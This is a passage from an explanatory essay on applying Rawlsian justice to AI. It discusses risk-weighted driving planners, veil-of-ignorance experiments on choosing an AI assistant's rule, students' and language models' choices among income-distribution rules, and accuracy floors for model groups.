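maximin cost  =  (greatest possible harm)^γ
```

Harm runs from 0 to 1, and γ is a number of at least 1 that reduces the maximin cost. Suppose one path has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of 0.9, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a harm of 0.5. The first has a lower expected harm, 0.00009 against 0.05. If γ is 1, a planner that adds the expected harm to the maximin cost picks the second path, with a total of 0.55 against 0.90. If γ is 30, it picks the first.

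Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The selfish planner considered only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each type of road user, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while those to the car itself rose by a smaller amount. However, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated accidents was similar with these two planners, perhaps because there were few accidents.

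The tests weighted the principles equally, left out responsibility and didn't cover maximin on its own. They are evidence that a car should consider other people's risks, but they don't show whether the worst-off person's risk should count for more.

### Decisions that developers can repeat or reverse

Most machine-learning decisions resemble the original position even less than crash decisions do. Developers can usually estimate how often a model will make each kind of mistake. They can replace a bad model, and a single mistake often matters little. If a film recommender suggests something dull, the viewer can stop watching. A recommender that judged each film only by the worst possible reaction to it would suggest only familiar films, and a betting program that judged bets the same way would never place one.

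When a system makes many small decisions, maximising the average usually makes more sense than guarding against the worst case. A robot vacuum cleaner that sometimes mistakes a crumb for part of the carpet will still do well overall if it is usually right. Rawls' conditions are more plausible for a national law or an international treaty on AI, which may be hard to reverse and could have terrible consequences that nobody can assign a probability to. Even there, the benefits of AI could be large, so people would probably care about gains above a secure minimum.

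This argument for the average has a gap, because repetition evens out people's losses only if the losses fall on different people each time. A speech recogniser that transcribes the South Jutland dialect poorly fails the same speakers every day, and thousands of good transcriptions for people in Copenhagen don't compensate them. A developer may also be able to reverse a decision but not the harm it has done. A hospital can withdraw a model that misses too many cancers in older patients, but by then some of those patients may be beyond treatment.

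Such cases call for special attention to the worst-served group, though not because of uncertainty. The hospital can measure how many cancers the model misses in each age group, so it doesn't need a rule for choosing without probabilities. To give older patients priority, it has to argue that their claim is stronger. Rawls' argument about undeserved luck is one way to do that and doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

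## Choosing an AI assistant's rule without knowing one's own position

Rawls thought that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose to give priority to the worst-off, while Harsanyi thought they would choose to maximise average utility. Researchers have since given real people versions of this choice, including one between rules for an AI assistant.

### The harvesting game

For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in the UK for five online studies and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant played in a group of four, and each player gathered trees in their own field. Some fields had many more trees than others, and every tree increased the player's bonus, up to £1.50. The other three players were computer programs, although in four of the studies the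 researchers told participants that these players were people.

An AI assistant also gathered trees, and the participant chose its rule. Under one rule, it collected as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. Under the other, it helped the players most disadvantaged at the start of the round. Some participants chose behind a "veil of ignorance", before learning which field was theirs, while the others already knew their field when they chose.

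| Study | Version of the game | Recruited | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description | 239 | 9.3 times higher |
| 2 | The same, with more people | 890 | 2.6 times higher |
| 3 | Participants moved a figure around the screen | 891 | 2.2 times higher |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 253 | 4.5 times higher |
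| 5 | Charts, with the rules labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference |

*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) reports that almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. It gives the share among people who knew their position as almost 25%, but also as about half the first figure, so that share is uncertain. If 75% choose this rule behind the veil, an effect of 9.3 implies that about 24% would choose it without the veil, while an effect of 2.6 implies about 54%. These estimates are rough because the analysis also took people's positions into account. The two largest studies found the smallest significant effects, so the veil probably makes less difference than the first study suggests.

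After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The most interesting answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but would now help someone else. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of people who had chosen behind the veil kept that rule, compared with 30% of people who had known their position. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, only 29% and 33%, respectively, kept their rule. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping their rule.

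When participants explained their choices in their own words, those behind the veil mentioned fairness or equality significantly more often in every study except the fourth. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5%, and political views for less than 3%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness matters more than caution in these choices.

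That conclusion is plausible, but participants gave their reasons only after choosing and playing. People who have just helped the worst-off are likely to call their choice fair. In study 4, the veil still had an effect although participants knew that the other players were programs, which can't be treated unfairly. Some may have been protecting themselves against being given a poor field, or following a habit of helping whoever has least.

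### What the game leaves out

Helping the worst-off in a small game is only part of what the difference principle requires. The game had no liberties or opportunities to protect, and players kept all the trees from their own fields. Suppose an hour of the assistant's work yields 10 trees in a sparse field or 30 in a dense one. If the players in the two fields could split the 30 trees equally, the worst-off player would get 15 instead of 10. Under the difference principle, the assistant should then work in the dense field, but neither rule in the game allowed sharing.

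The game also offered only two rules. Someone who wanted a decent minimum for everyone and then the largest possible harvest could not choose that. They might well have picked help for the worst-off as the closest option, and would then have been counted as supporters of Rawls. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed rules because these rules did well in earlier experiments.

### Students who chose a floor

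Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report the best known of those experiments, with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, five students learned about four rules for choosing among income distributions. Each made four paid choices, then drew a slip from a bag to find out their income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income.

The five then had to agree on one rule for a larger payment, without knowing which distributions it would apply to or which class they would be in. Discussions averaged about 25 minutes, and the final vote was secret and had to be unanimous. If a group couldn't agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

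The students practised on the example below. The class sizes come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), and the averages follow from them.

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Next 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
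| Middle 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Next 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Poorest 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| Rule that selects it | Highest average | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 | Highest minimum (maximin) |

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three quarters chose the average with a floor, ten chose the highest average, and one chose maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected maximin to be more attractive in versions of the experiment that had lower bottom incomes or asked students to divide losses instead of gains, but it was still the least popular rule overall.

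Students said they wanted nobody to go without food or shelter, but they also wanted the chance to earn a lot. Many worried that a high guaranteed minimum would discourage people from working. This worry is a poor reason to reject the difference principle, which already takes incentives into account, and it is even less relevant to machine learning.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote a better reason from the philosopher R. M. Hare. People insure their houses against fire to rule out a calamity, not to make the worst outcome as good as possible. In the example, moving from Distribution 4 to Distribution 3 costs the poorest $1,000 and raises the average by $1,800. Someone who thinks $14,000 is enough to live on may find the trade worthwhile.

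The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, but $19,700 in Warsaw.

### Language models in the students' place

Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of language models. They instructed each model to behave like a student, gave it a limited memory and an imaginary bank balance, and had the group take turns speaking. The main test used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Other tests used three Chinese models or three from US companies, or changed the language of the instructions.

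| | Maximin | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (34 groups) | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini models (33) | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models (33) | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Other US models (33) | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Instructions in English (34) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Instructions in Mandarin (34) | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
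| Instructions in Spanish (34) | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

The average with a floor was the most common choice in every test, but the Chinese models chose maximin almost as often. With only three models from each country, the difference may be due to particular models rather than their countries. Comparing the students' rate of disagreement with Gemini's lower rate is also misleading because, according to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, the only groups that failed to agree were seven in Poland, where the researchers made them vote after five minutes.

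A language model has no income or social class to protect when it chooses behind the veil, but *Justice After Identity* points out that it may repeat the dominant views in its training text, or the language of fairness that its developers rewarded. The paper proposes describing imaginary societies with invented group names, to test whether a model responds to people's circumstances or to familiar labels. Gemini reproduced the most popular result of the original experiment, but its training text may have included accounts of that experiment.

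### A floor for accuracy

A developer can apply the students' favourite rule to models by setting an upper limit, c, on every group's error:

```
choose θ to minimise   p_1·R_1(θ) + ... + p_G·R_G(θ)
subject to             R_g(θ) ≤ c   for every group g
```

One way to train such a model is to raise a group's weight while its error is above c and let the weight fall back towards the group's share of the data once the error drops below c. Under maximin, the worst-served group keeps its extra weight no matter how well the model serves it.

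Suppose group A makes up 90% of users and group B 10%, and the developer has three new models:

| | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 96% | 78% | 94.2% |
| Model Q | 92% | 84% | 91.2% |
| Model R | 86% | 85% | 85.9% |

Maximising the average selects P, and maximin selects R. Maximising the average with a floor of 80% selects Q. Among 1,000 users, choosing R over Q would mean one more correct prediction for B and 54 fewer for A. The 80% floor avoids that exchange, but a floor of 75% would select P and one of 85% would select R.

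A floor also differs from maximin when the data are poor. If B's records are so noisy that no model can exceed 75% for B, a floor of 80% rules out every model. The developer then has to lower the floor, improve the records or release nothing. Maximin always selects a model, even if the best available one is too inaccurate to use. A hospital benefits from being able to reject every model, provided that patients have a reasonable alternative.

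The developer also needs enough data to know whether a model meets the floor. With 200 test examples from B, Q's 84% accuracy has a margin of error of about five points, so its true accuracy could be below 80%.

### Rawls' reply, applied to error rates

Rawls found mixed rules like this hard to argue against because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his strongest arguments against utilitarianism were about liberty. Those arguments don't apply to a society that already protects liberty, opportunity and a decent minimum, so his reply is about what happens above the minimum.

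He argued that the better-off could still gain at the expense of the worse-off. For example, when more people look for work, wages may fall, which benefits owners and many consumers but hurts low-paid workers. If those workers lost their self-respect and withdrew from politics, the society might still be stable, but only because they had given up hope of changing it, not because they thought it was just.

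The structure of Rawls' reciprocity argument carries over easily. Moving from Model R to Model Q gives A six points and takes one from B. But Rawls had in mind people who contribute to a shared economy. Hospitals that train a model together are in a similar position, as are customers whose recordings improve a speech recogniser. A patient whose scan a finished model reads may have contributed nothing to it, so that patient's claim needs another basis, such as the argument about undeserved luck.

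A one-point difference in one model's accuracy is unlikely to affect anyone's self-respect, but failures can add up. Suppose someone needs five automated systems to work in turn, each as accurate as Model Q and each making mistakes independently of the others. All five would work for 66% of A's members but only 42% of B's. People who keep running into these failures could reasonably conclude that nobody designed the systems with them in mind. But using Model R everywhere would raise B's figure only to 44%, so the argument supports building better systems more than it supports preferring maximin to a floor.

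**Stability.** In the drop-out model of Hashimoto and colleagues, users leave when their own error is high, so a high enough floor can keep them even if the rule isn't maximin. Rawls was more concerned with people who can't leave, such as defendants whom a court assesses with a risk score. They may obey the court without accepting its authority, and a floor they had no part in setting might not change that.

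Rawls' objection that people will keep disagreeing about the minimum applies fully to choosing an AI assistant's rule, as the students' floors suggest. The objection is weaker where an independent standard exists, such as a detection rate that doctors already require of a screening test. Maximin doesn't need a minimum, but the developer still has to decide which groups to count, and people can disagree about that too.

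### Does popularity make a rule just?

Rawls based his theory on what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, where they would set the terms of their whole lives without knowing who they were. The students knew who they were and played for a few dollars, so their choices don't necessarily refute him. Frohlich and Oppenheimer themselves say that near consensus gives a rule ethical standing only to the extent that the experiment makes people reason impartially.

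Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, agree that majority support doesn't make a view of justice right, but they think popular judgments can contribute to what Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Philosophers usually rely on their own judgments for this, which may reflect the biases of well-paid professors.

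Their survey also shows how hard it is to decide which judgments to use. People choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than when they divide income among others as a planner would. A developer is often more like the planner, since they may not belong to any of the groups the model serves. People also care a great deal about whether an income difference comes from effort or luck. A patient has usually done nothing to earn a more accurate diagnosis, so support for letting people keep what they earn is little help in deciding how to distribute accuracy.

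In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel call their study a proof of concept and say that such experiments can't replace democratic decisions. A health service could use one to find out which floor patients would choose before they knew their own group, and then defend that floor in public. It should also consider the patients' reasons. Hare's point about insurance would deserve an answer even if few people accepted it, and the worry about incentives doesn't apply to a diagnostic model, however many students shared it.
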